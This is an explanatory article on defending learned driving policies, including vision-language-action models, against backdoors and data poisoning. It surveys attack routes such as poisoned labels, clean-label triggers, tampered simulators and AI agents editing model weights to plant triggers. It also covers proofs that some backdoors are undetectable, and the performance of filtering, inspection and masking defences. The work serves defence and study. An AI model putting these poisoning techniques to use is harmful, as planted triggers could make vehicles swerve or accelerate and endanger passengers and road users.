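# Defending learned driving policies against backdoors and data poisoning

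## How a hidden trigger gets into a driving policy

A driving policy is a function that takes what a car senses and returns a planned path, or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. Engineers once wrote most of that function by hand, but now a neural network often learns it from recorded drives or from practice in a simulator. Anyone who can alter what the network learns from can alter how the car drives. Tampering with the training data is called data poisoning. It can leave a backdoor in the trained policy, which is a hidden rule that does nothing until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears. The policy passes its ordinary tests, but when a particular sticker, object or manoeuvre comes into view, the car swerves or brakes for no reason that a passenger could see.

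Developers can defend against hidden triggers in the training data, during training, while testing the finished policy, or on the road. They can also repair a policy they already suspect. Not every developer has all of these options. For example, a company that bought a finished policy doesn't have the training recordings, so it can't search them for tampering as the company that trained the policy could.

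### How a car learns to drive from data

Older self-driving systems use a chain of separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) traces the move from these systems to end-to-end policies, in which a single network turns sensor input into driving actions.

The simplest way to train one is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. The network receives recorded scenes and adjusts its weights until its output matches what the human driver did. That output is often a list of waypoints,

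$$a_t = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\},$$

the positions the car should reach at fixed moments over the next few seconds. The recordings contain no account of why the driver braked. The network has only the pairing of scene and action to go on.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed set of recorded drives, but each recorded step carries a reward, for example for progress towards the destination. The policy $\pi$ aims at the largest expected total instead of copying the driver:

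$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An attacker can falsify the rewards as well as the actions. In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the policy gathers its own experience by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

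Some planners build an explicit description of the scene before planning a path. VAD, a planner from 2023, represents lane boundaries and road users as vectors (short lists of numbers) and plans from those. This helps a defender, who can delete or change the vector for a single car and see whether the planned path changes.

The newest family, vision-language-action models, starts from a large model already trained on images and text. Hu and colleagues write such a policy as $a_t = H(F(x))$. The backbone $F$ converts the input $x$, which combines camera images, a written instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection" and the car's own speed, into an internal representation. The action head $H$ converts this into waypoints or controls, $a_t$. Policies of several kinds may also use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the scene will change. With each part they borrow,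 developers rely more on training done by others.

### What makes it a backdoor

Let $\pi$ be the policy that clean training would have produced, $\pi^{+}$ the policy with the backdoor, $s$ an ordinary scene, and $\delta(s)$ the same scene with the trigger added. A backdoor satisfies two conditions:

$$\pi^{+}(s) \approx \pi(s) \quad \text{for ordinary scenes } s$$

$$\pi^{+}(\delta(s)) \in A^{+}(s) \quad \text{for triggered scenes } \delta(s)$$

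$A^{+}(s)$ is the set of outputs the attacker would accept, for example every path that veers sharply left. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) states these two conditions for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and they apply unchanged to driving. Real attacks meet both conditions only approximately. The first condition keeps the backdoored policy in use, since a policy that drove badly in general would never get past testing.

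*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of the first condition, requiring only that the poisoned policy earn about as much reward as a clean one, not that it choose the same actions. This standard is more realistic for a defender, who in practice has no clean version of the policy to compare with. Even if one were available, a difference in actions would prove little, because two clean training runs with different random starting weights also disagree about individual actions.

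Almost anything a car can sense could serve as a trigger. The classic form is a patch, a small fixed pattern in the image. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the patch to 2017 work on image classifiers. An everyday object can also be a trigger, like the red balloon that sets off sudden acceleration in *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. Reflections and graffiti are harder to recognise as out of place because both are common on streets. If the policy also reads text, the trigger can be a phrase in the instruction. The backdoor in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) activates only when certain graffiti and a certain cross-lingual expression occur together. The trigger can also be the way other vehicles move, such as two cars overtaking at the same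 moment in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

A trigger is easy to confuse with an adversarial patch, a pattern that causes errors in a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker finds the pattern after training by searching for a weakness the model already has. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which repeated black-and-white stripes disrupt the software that estimates distance, so a vehicle may misjudge how far away an obstacle is. NIST classifies such attacks as evasion and backdoors as poisoning, which happens during training.

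The practical test for a backdoor is to show the same signal to a clean policy. *BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, did this for adaptive cruise control, using a lead car that sped up and slowed down in a fixed rhythm. The poisoned controller crashed in every trial and the clean one in none. These were classical feedback controllers with a handful of tuned parameters, not neural networks, but the same comparison is the right one for learned policies. Hardening a finished policy against adversarial patches may not remove a backdoor, because the policy learned its response to the trigger as correct behaviour.

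The word "backdoor" has a second, unrelated meaning in the statistics of cause and effect, where it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that rain makes drivers slow down and also makes them switch on the wipers. In recorded drives, moving wipers will then go together with low speed, although they do not cause it. Rain is a confounder, a variable that influences both and so makes them correlate. Pearl's formula removes its effect by comparing drives with and without wipers inside each kind of weather $w$, then averaging according to how common each kind is:

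$$P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{wipers})) = \sum_{w} P(\text{slow} \mid \text{wipers}, w)\, P(w)$$

The $do$ means that someone switches the wipers on regardless of the weather. Researchers call this formula "backdoor adjustment". It appears in work on training driving policies, and a defence against backdoors could use it, but it has nothing to do with attackers. Calling it "confounder adjustment" avoids confusion with the security sense of "backdoor".

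### Where the attacker gets in, and what the defender still holds

Someone who supplies or labels the data can plant a trigger most directly. Driving datasets need a lot of annotation, and outside firms do much of it. Chen and colleagues point out that Scale AI is credited with labelling the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and that BDD100K relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for piecework. They model the attacker as a dishonest annotator who can insert drives containing the trigger and rewrite the recorded actions and rewards, but knows nothing about the training algorithm. In their main experiments, the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that the attacker alters or adds, is 10%. A labelling contractor could manage that more easily than a stranger who slips a few files into a shared collection. Burbano and colleagues add another route, through the data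 loggers aboard a manufacturer's own test vehicles.

An attacker may not need to touch the training files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) placed electronic billboards beside traffic lights in a simulated town while a car's traffic-light classifier was retraining there. Each billboard showed a dog, a cat or a fish, depending on the colour of the light. Human labellers recorded every colour correctly, but the classifier still came to use the animals as evidence. When the attacker later swapped the pictures, its accuracy fell from 98% to 77% with billboards at only 3 of the 37 lights, and to 34% with billboards at all of them. The experiment tested one perception component, not a whole driving policy, but it shows why checking labels is not enough. Attacks of this kind are usually called *clean-label* attacks. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning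 Policies* (2025) reports that policies trained by imitation are highly vulnerable to them and that standard evaluation can overlook the damage.

A defender whose data came from a bad supplier is still in the best position of all. The defender holds the recordings, runs the training and owns the weights, so every type of defence is at least possible. But many defences implicitly require a clean set, a collection of drives that the defender can be sure nobody altered, and the defender may not have even a small one.

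The risk is greater when the attacker supplies the trained weights. Large vision-language models are expensive to train, so developers download them from public hubs and adapt them. Dabholkar and colleagues had commercial AI agents plant backdoors in open models by editing the weights directly, with no poisoned data and no training. The edits cost less than 30 dollars per model in agent fees, and in one case changed only 0.0003% of the weights. The edited models were content filters and text readers, not driving policies, and the trigger was a faint pattern in an image file that the attacker submits directly. A car gets its images from its own cameras, and Chen and colleagues note that visual triggers on the road are sensitive to distance, viewpoint and lighting. A pattern that faint would probably be lost, though a bolder one might not be.

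Poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved sets of weights) are also a concern outside driving. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses them as ways to hijack AI agents that write software. In driving, the compromised component may also be a model that supplies input to the policy. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets a video world model, which learns to predict a clear road after seeing a certain delivery rider. The module that plans the path then plans from that false prediction.

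A defender who downloads a model's weights has no training data to filter, but can still inspect the model, test it with altered scenes and retrain it on a small clean set of their own drives. In experiments by Dabholkar and colleagues, an AI agent that read only the weights flagged every model with a backdoor and no model without one. However, they attacked only five models, which is a small sample for a general claim.

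Some defenders have no access to the policy's weights. A carmaker that buys a sealed driving unit, or an outside examiner, can only feed it scenes and observe its outputs. They cannot change the weights, so the policy is frozen. A developer with full access may also keep a policy frozen to avoid having to retest it. The remaining defences for a frozen policy are cleaning inputs before they reach it, monitoring its behaviour, and auditing it from outside.

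The third way a trigger can enter a driving policy is through an untrusted simulator. Rathbun and colleagues hid an attack inside a simulator, and the backdoor survived the transfer to real laboratory robots, one of which had to cross a mock intersection. In this kind of attack, the developer controls the training code, the rewards and the weights, but all the training experience comes from the compromised simulator, so that simulator can't provide a clean baseline for comparison. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, but they concede that reading it may not reveal the attack.

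Researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own systems. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a backdoor attack on a vehicle in service. The real poisoning cases that NIST lists concern Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. NIST describes poisoning as hard to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but all three systems kept learning after release from whatever the public sent them. A manufacturer that retrains on what its fleet sees has a milder form of the same exposure, which the billboard attack exploited. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because a backdoor leaves no trace in the driving logs if its trigger has never appeared, and one that did fire could easily be mistaken for an ordinary software fault.

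### How to read the numbers

Work on attacks and defences often uses three measures. *Clean performance* is how well a policy drives without the trigger, and *triggered performance* is how well it drives with it. The *attack success rate* is how often the trigger causes the behaviour the attacker wants. In the invented figures below, each policy drives 100 routes without the trigger and 100 with it. The attacker wants a sudden left turn, which always ends the drive.

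| Policy | Routes completed, no trigger | Routes completed, trigger present | Sudden left turns, trigger present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 95 | 8 | 90 |
| Poisoned, defence A | 94 | 60 | 5 |
| Poisoned, defence B | 70 | 68 | 3 |

The undefended policy has a clean performance of 95%, a triggered performance of 8% and an attack success rate of 90%. Its clean performance shows no sign of the backdoor. Attack success alone would overstate the benefit of Defence A, which cuts it to 5% but still leaves the car failing on 40 of the 100 triggered routes, perhaps because it now stops in the road instead of turning. Defence B almost eliminates the trigger's effect but makes the car fail on 25 more routes when nobody is attacking. Since an attack may never come, those failures could matter more than the protection.

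Published attack success rates measure different things. Dabholkar and colleagues divide the number of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output by the number of inputs that did not already produce it without the trigger. For policies with continuous controls, Rathbun and colleagues count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of the attacker's target, whether or not a crash follows. Chen and colleagues report how often the car fails to reach its destination, which can happen for many reasons. On their hardest maps, a clean agent failed on 18% of drives with no trigger present, so the attack cannot account for all of the 56% failure rate of a poisoned agent under one of their triggers. Their main results also omit a clean agent facing the trigger manoeuvre, which is the case corresponding to the 95 in the top row above. Without it, readers cannot tell how many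 of the extra failures come from the backdoor and how many from two other cars driving awkwardly nearby.

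## Why a trigger is a spurious correlation, and why data alone may not reveal it

A policy trained by imitation learns whatever in the scene predicts the driver's action. A red light predicts braking because it is a reason to brake. Other features predict an action without being a reason for it, and these correlations are called spurious. Ordinary driving data contains many of them by accident. A trigger is a spurious correlation that an attacker adds deliberately, and the policy learns it in the same way as the others.

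### The causal graph of poisoning

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose an attacker goes through a set of recorded frames and decides, frame by frame, which ones to poison. Call that decision $A$. Where $A = 1$, the attacker adds a sticker to the image and changes the recorded action to "accelerate". If $T$ is the presence of the sticker and $Y$ the recorded action, the graph is

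$$T \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$$

No arrow runs from $T$ to $Y$, because the sticker never caused a driver to speed up. The two are still correlated in the data because $A$ sets both, which makes $A$ a confounder. In *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also concluded that the attack acts as a confounder in poisoned training sets for neural networks in general.

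Natural shortcuts have a graph of much the same shape. In *CADET*, a method for auditing driving planners, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the attacker's decision with the scene's context, $C$. Context covers weather, road geometry, traffic density and biases in data collection, and it influences both what the car perceives and what the driver does. Their example is a planner that slows down near a particular building façade because the recorded drivers often slowed down there.

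An attacker can make a spurious correlation more consistent than one that comes from the surroundings. A façade stands in one street, so recordings from other streets weaken the correlation. An attacker can put a sticker in recordings from every town and every kind of weather, with "accelerate" beside it each time. In natural data, such a perfect correlation would be bad luck. Guo and colleagues note that a correlation holding across all the training environments defeats two common checks. Deleting the object changes the plan a lot, and the size of the change stays steady from one environment to the next, just as it would for a real cause.

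### When every recorded action is correct

In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the recorded actions unchanged and adds the trigger only to frames already labeled with the target action. The causal arrow then runs from the action to the trigger, $Y \rightarrow T$, but the correlation in the data is the same.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* tested this on Car Racing, a simple driving game with 96-by-96-pixel images and five possible actions: gas, brake, left, right and nothing. The demonstrations came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers put a red 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner of some of the frames where it pressed the gas, then trained a small image network to copy the agent. Marking 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of all the data, was enough to give the attacker almost complete control.

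| Patch in the training data | Mean reward, no trigger | Patched frames answered with "gas" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 841 | 31% |
| Red square | 839 | 96% |
| Fixed square of random noise | 837 | 80% |

The reward in ordinary driving hardly changed until the patch appeared in 70 to 80% of the gas frames, when it began to fall. Making the patch bigger than about 5 by 5 pixels did not help the attacker, so the number of poisoned frames seems to matter more than the size of the patch.

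The experiment also shows that the harm depends on when the trigger appears, since pressing the gas on a straight road does no damage. An attacker limited to 100 triggered frames lowered the mean reward from 833 to 795 by choosing them at random. An attacker with the same limit who waited for moments when the policy was almost certain of some other action lowered it to about −4,700, though the reward varied widely between drives. This attacker needed to see only the probabilities the policy gave to each action.

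As with the billboards beside the traffic lights, checking the labels would reveal nothing. Anyone who looks at the images can easily see the red square, but the noise patch is harder to see. The setting also makes the attack easier, because the patch always fills the same pixels, which a roadside sticker would not.

The poisoning still leaves one trace in the data: gas frames made up about 46% of the dataset but 100% of the frames with a patch. A defender could search for features that, like the patch, appear disproportionately often with one action.

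### Scoring the correlation

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, built a filter on this idea for text classifiers. For a feature $a$, such as a word, and a label $y$, they compute

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of examples containing $a$ that carry the label $y$, and $n$ is the number of examples containing $a$. The formula calls for the unbiased probability of $y$ given $a$, which is unknown, so He and colleagues substitute $p(y)$, the label's share of the whole training set. The score is the number of standard errors between the feature's label share and the overall share. They discard the examples containing features with extreme outlying scores, which in their data lay about 18 standard deviations or more from the average across all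 features.

On film reviews with 20% of the training data poisoned, the filter cut the average attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered reviews that received the attacker's label, from 98.6% to 14.0%. An unpoisoned classifier gave that label to 9.6% of them, so little of the backdoor was left. The filter also removed between 17 and 27% of the clean training examples, but accuracy on clean reviews did not fall. It did worse on news articles when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word. It removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because the rest were enough to teach the classifier to link the trigger to the attacker's label.

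The method assumes, as earlier work on language data did, that a legitimate simple feature should be spread evenly over the labels. This is reasonable for single words, since the word "film" should not determine whether a review is favourable. The assumption is false in driving, where single features are supposed to determine the action.

In an invented dataset of 10,000 frames, 20% are labeled "accelerate", 100 contain a sticker, and 2,000 contain a green light.

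| Feature | Frames | Share labelled "accelerate" | Standard error | $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sticker (trigger) | 100 | 100% | 0.040 | 20 |
| Green light (real cause) | 2,000 | 60% | 0.0089 | 45 |

The green light scores more than twice as high as the trigger sticker, so a cut-off low enough to catch the sticker would also delete at least the 1,200 frames in which drivers accelerated on green. The policy most needs those frames to learn what a green light means.

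This happens because, for a fixed label share, the score grows with the square root of $n$, the number of frames containing the feature, so common features score higher. The sticker would have to appear in 500 frames, a poisoning rate of 5%, to match the green light's score, and an attacker who can succeed with fewer has good reason to use fewer. Ranking features by label share alone would put the sticker first in this example. But if the sign for a motorway slip road also appeared in 100 frames, and drivers accelerated in all of them, the sign and the sticker would have identical counts, and no score computed from those counts could separate them.

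### Why adjusting for the confounder fails

The attacker's decision is a confounder, so Pearl's confounder adjustment looks like the right tool. The poisoned and unpoisoned frames correspond to the kinds of weather in the wiper example.

What follows is a derivation from the graph, not an experimental result. Assume that the attacker picks frames at random, and take the invented dataset again, with 100 poisoned frames out of 10,000. For the action "accelerate" and a sticker that is present, the formula has two terms:

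$$P(\text{acc.} \mid do(T{=}1)) = \underbrace{P(\text{acc.} \mid T{=}1, A{=}1)}_{1} \times 0.01 \; + \; \underbrace{P(\text{acc.} \mid T{=}1, A{=}0)}_{?} \times 0.99$$

The defender doesn't know which frames have $A = 1$, so the data can't be split into the two groups. Even if the defender knew $A$, a second obstacle would remain. The term with the question mark is the share of drivers who accelerate when the sticker is there and nobody has tampered with the frame. The recordings contain no such frame, because the sticker appears only where the attacker put it. That share could be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer could be anything from 0.01 to 1. The recordings are equally compatible with a sticker that has no effect on drivers and one that makes every driver accelerate. More recordings from the same source would not narrow the range.

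Clean-label poisoning is no easier to detect from the data alone. The attacker adds the trigger to examples that already have the target action, so the action determines the trigger. But the trigger and action occur together as often as they would if the trigger determined the action.

The first obstacle, that the confounder is unobserved, is well known outside security. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of causal methods, notes that this makes the adjustment hard to apply directly, and describes methods that build a substitute for the confounder out of learned features. Causal training for driving policies depends on how good that substitute is. In *Mind Control through Causal Inference*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025) analysed learning from poisoned images theoretically and found that a model keeps its integrity if training supplies both the image and $A$,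 the indicator of whether it was attacked. Even with $A$, the second obstacle remains, because the training data contain no clean frames with the trigger in them. If a network is given such a frame marked as clean, it will probably ignore the trigger, but that is an expectation about how networks generalise, and the data do not guarantee it.

### Triggers and ordinary features

A person can see that a slip-road sign belongs on a road and a sticker doesn't, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that examining the images as well as the counts does not, in general, help to identify a trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct labels. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is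 odd but plausible, and it isn't clear that a detector should flag it. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph can be enough to make a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a theorem. Still, a detector that made no assumptions would need a mathematical description of what natural images, including street scenes, look like, and nobody has one.

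They also identified what each existing defence assumes. Some assume that poisoned examples are separate from clean ones in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows the defence can prevent this separation. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is not true of a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples contribute nothing to accuracy on clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate this. Certified defences, which come with a proof, need every important feature to appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. This condition seems especially doubtful for driving, where a child running into the road is a rare event that the policy must handle correctly.

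Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples containing a feature when $k$ other examples with that feature were in the training set. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

the gain from one more such example. If an attack works, $g$ must climb from low to high as the poisoned examples come in, so the strength must be large somewhere along the way. And if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to ignore it.

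To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each setting on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs. Deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from as low as 11% to between 83 and 85% in all eight attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With 5% of the data poisoned, the method at first missed one attack because half of the dataset already held so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero until they switched to smaller subsets.

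Training 100,000 driving policies to clean one dataset is impractical. A more basic problem is that a level-crossing barrier in 100 frames, all labelled "brake", may be about as strong a feature as a sticker in 100 frames. Deleting the barrier frames would leave the policy few other chances to learn to brake for barriers.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have proved stronger limits on detection when the attacker supplies the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions. One works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives a different answer when tiny adjustments to the input encode a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs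 from the original.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers random Fourier features, a simple method that fits a model to randomly chosen functions of the input, and there is a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer. Modern driving policies are far more complicated, and a signature spread over tiny adjustments to the input would be unlikely to remain intact when captured by a car's camera. Still, a developer who buys a trained policy can't treat a clean test report as proof that it has no backdoor.

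Neither construction goes through the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would not achieve the same secrecy. Kaneko (2026) proved a result in that direction in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the victim's model must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as trigger or not, can repeat the training and learn the rule about as accurately, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too complicated for this defender to learn.

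Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger was a large number at one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reached 85 to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than random guessing.

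This result helps only a defender who has examples already marked as triggers, and a developer who suspects nothing has none. The marks are the same missing information as $A$ in the causal graph. They might become available after a crash, when investigators know which object to look at. The theorem also doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the images but leaves the labels unchanged.

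In a theoretical paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. They draw the trigger at random because letting the attacker choose it would make planting an undetectable backdoor too easy. Attackers can choose the trigger on a real road, so the random-trigger assumption does not hold there.

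### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Its simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the defence picks a random $u$, has the program work out $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels. The program never receives the original input, so an error planted on that input does no harm, and a majority vote over many values of $u$ removes most of the remaining errors.

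The same method works on a learned model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. When they lie close to a linear function, the defender draws a line through the suspect input, reads the model's output at two random points on the line, and extrapolates back to the input. Repeating this and taking the median gives an estimate that the attacker can shift only slightly. The procedure needs no clean labelled data, but it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. In the basic version, the magnification grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which is in the millions for a camera image.

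Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that without some assumption of this kind, cleaning a suspect model is in general no easier than training a new one. The assumption concerns the true relation between inputs and correct answers, which the attacker cannot alter. But the relation between a street scene and the right steering angle is almost certainly not linear, and nobody has shown that it belongs to any of the families these proofs cover.

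### What a defender has to bring from outside

A trusted clean set, even a small one, provides frames that are certain to have $A = 0$. A policy trained only on those frames cannot have learned the attacker's rule, so it can serve as a baseline. But the set is unlikely to contain the trigger, so the defender still has to work out what to test.

Interventions produce the frames that the confounder adjustment lacks. Pasting the sticker into a clean scene and asking human drivers what they would do estimates the unknown term directly. Showing the altered scene to the policy reveals whether the policy depends on the sticker. Both tests require a list of candidate objects. The geometry of a scene can shorten that list because it shows whether an object could physically affect the car, and poisoned labels don't change it. This check would miss a trigger made of real traffic, such as two cars overtaking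 at once.

Assuming that the trigger is strong or small requires the least of a defender, but an attacker can plan around it. *EX-RAY* (2021), a method for telling planted triggers from natural ones in image classifiers, describes scanners that flag a model as poisoned if a small pattern can change its output. Small natural patterns, such as the eyes and beak of a junco (a songbird), can also do this, and a planted trigger can be large. A scanner that relies on size alone will therefore flag some clean models and miss some backdoored ones.

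## Filtering poisoned drives and limiting their influence

A developer who has the training recordings can defend the policy before it learns the trigger. One option is to find and delete the poisoned drives, which works only if they look different from the rest. Another is to leave them in but train so that a few drives can't change what the policy does. This works only if few of the drives are poisoned.

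Much of the evidence comes from trajectory prediction, the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where other road users will go in the next few seconds. A predictor is not a driving policy, but the planner relies on its forecasts. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a neighbouring car will cut in, the planner may brake or swerve.

### Looking for paths that don't belong

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) poisoned a prediction network called Autobot. They trained it on nuScenes, which has about 32,000 training examples recorded in Boston and Singapore. In each poisoned example, one vehicle performed the trigger, and the attacker replaced a second vehicle's true future path with hard braking or a right-hand curve.

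Some triggers worked badly. A car at a fixed distance ahead or behind is common, so the training data contained many examples where the trigger was present and nothing unusual followed. A car braking at a random position was also hard to learn. With 30% of the data poisoned, it raised the average error on clean scenes from 3.5 metres to more than 5, which a developer would probably notice. A car braking at a particular position worked with only 5% of the data poisoned. Forecasts strayed 6.7 metres on average from the true path when the trigger was present and the target vehicle was braking, while the error on clean scenes rose by less than a metre. The trigger car could even be behind the target, where it should hardly matter.

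Their simplest defence was an off-road check, which compares each recorded path with the map and flags those that leave the road. With the curve as the target, the share of off-road paths rose from 5% in clean data to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and to about 17% at 30%. This rise is useful for detecting that a dataset has been poisoned, but the check is poor at removing the poisoned scenes. At the 10% rate, if 5% of the clean paths still leave the road, they account for 4.5 of the 9 percentage points, so the check flags fewer than half of the poisoned paths. Deleting every flagged scene would leave a dataset that is still about 6% poisoned, and 5% was enough for the attack. It would also remove 5% of the clean scenes.

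The check fails completely when the target is braking, because the car stays on its original path and only slows down. The off-road share was 4% at a 10% poisoning rate and 3% at a 30% rate, both lower than in clean data.

An attacker can also disguise a malicious path by changing the map. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023), the attacker slightly alters a vehicle's past movement, gives it a malicious future path, and bends the map's lanes until that path follows the road. The attacker keeps a bend only if the path stays on the road and points along the lane, so the result passes an off-road check as an ordinary drive on a curved road. Comparing the lanes with an independent copy of the map should expose the change.

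Messaoud and colleagues also tried clustering, which sorts the recorded future paths into groups of similar shape. A person then looks at a few scenes from each group. If a share $p$ of a group is poisoned, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen scenes include no poisoned one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If half the scenes in a group are poisoned, an inspector who views seven at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing only clean ones. Across all groups, the inspector would need to view fewer than 200 of about 9,000 scenes, even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

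This result is less impressive than it sounds, because by the same formula, an inspector who ignored the groups and picked 90 scenes at random from a dataset with 5% poisoning would also have a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned scene. Clustering should help more at lower rates. At 0.5%, random picking takes 919 scenes for the same chance, whereas an inspector checking a group made up mostly of poisoned paths would still find one within a few scenes. But the calculation used the true number of poisoned scenes in each group, which a real inspector doesn't know. Messaoud and colleagues had also chosen target paths that were unusual in nuScenes, where most cars drive straight. Poisoned paths that resembled common ones would be scattered among the ordinary groups.

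Inspection takes staff time but doesn't reduce clean performance, because it doesn't alter training. It relies on the inspector recognising a malicious path on sight, and after finding one poisoned scene, the inspector still has to find and remove the others.

### Hiding parts of the scene during training

Masking leaves the poisoned scenes in the data but hides parts of every scene at random, so the network has fewer chances to connect the trigger with the target. Messaoud and colleagues measured how far the forecasts were from the attacker's chosen path when the trigger was present, so a larger distance means a weaker backdoor.

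Masking each of the other road users with a probability of 75% worked well at a poisoning rate of 10%. The forecasts were on average 7.5 metres from the attacker's path, within about a metre of the distance for a network trained without poisoned data. The error on clean scenes grew by roughly 10 centimetres. At a poisoning rate of 30%, however, masking increased the distance from the attacker's path by only 80 centimetres, and the network still learned the backdoor.

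The difference may come from how many poisoned examples still show the trigger car. Masking leaves it visible in a quarter of them, which is 2.5% of the dataset at the lower rate and 7.5% at the higher one. Without masking, the attack needed about 5%.

The other two versions were less effective. Erasing all past movement and keeping only each vehicle's last position increased the distance from the attacker's path by about 2 metres at the 10% rate and 30 centimetres at the 30% rate, while raising the clean error by 2 centimetres. Hiding a random half of the past movement had the worst trade-off. It added half a metre to the clean error and about the same to the distance from the attacker's path, but at the 30% rate it barely affected the backdoor.

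The small increases in error on clean data are averages over scenes in which most cars go straight. A driving policy trained with three quarters of the traffic hidden could do much worse in the rare scenes where it has to brake because of another car's movement, and the average error over nuScenes would barely change.

### When the trigger is other cars' movements

Chen and colleagues tested defences against their attack on complete driving policies. The attack poisons 10% of the data, and its trigger can be two cars overtaking at once, one on each side. The policies drive in MetaDrive, a simulator that supplies 259 numbers describing the car's motion, its route and the distances to nearby objects. BAFFLE (Gong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attack on offline reinforcement learning, also covered driving tasks but used a fixed patch as its trigger. Chen and colleagues argue that most existing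 detectors don't work on moving triggers because they look for fixed patterns.

A policy trained only on the poisoned drives also reacted when a single car passed. It failed on 78 to 100% of drives with harmless manoeuvres that resembled the trigger. Adding an equal number of near-miss drives, which showed similar manoeuvres followed by normal driving, cut the false activations to 13% or less.

The near misses also make the backdoor harder to find. Test drivers are less likely to set it off by accident, and a correlation score for "a car is passing" no longer stands out, because only two cars passing at once predict the swerve. Such simultaneous passes are rare, making up about 0.13% of passing events in a sample of American traffic recordings. Counting them would reveal a dataset in which a tenth of the drives contained one, but the defender would have to think of counting them.

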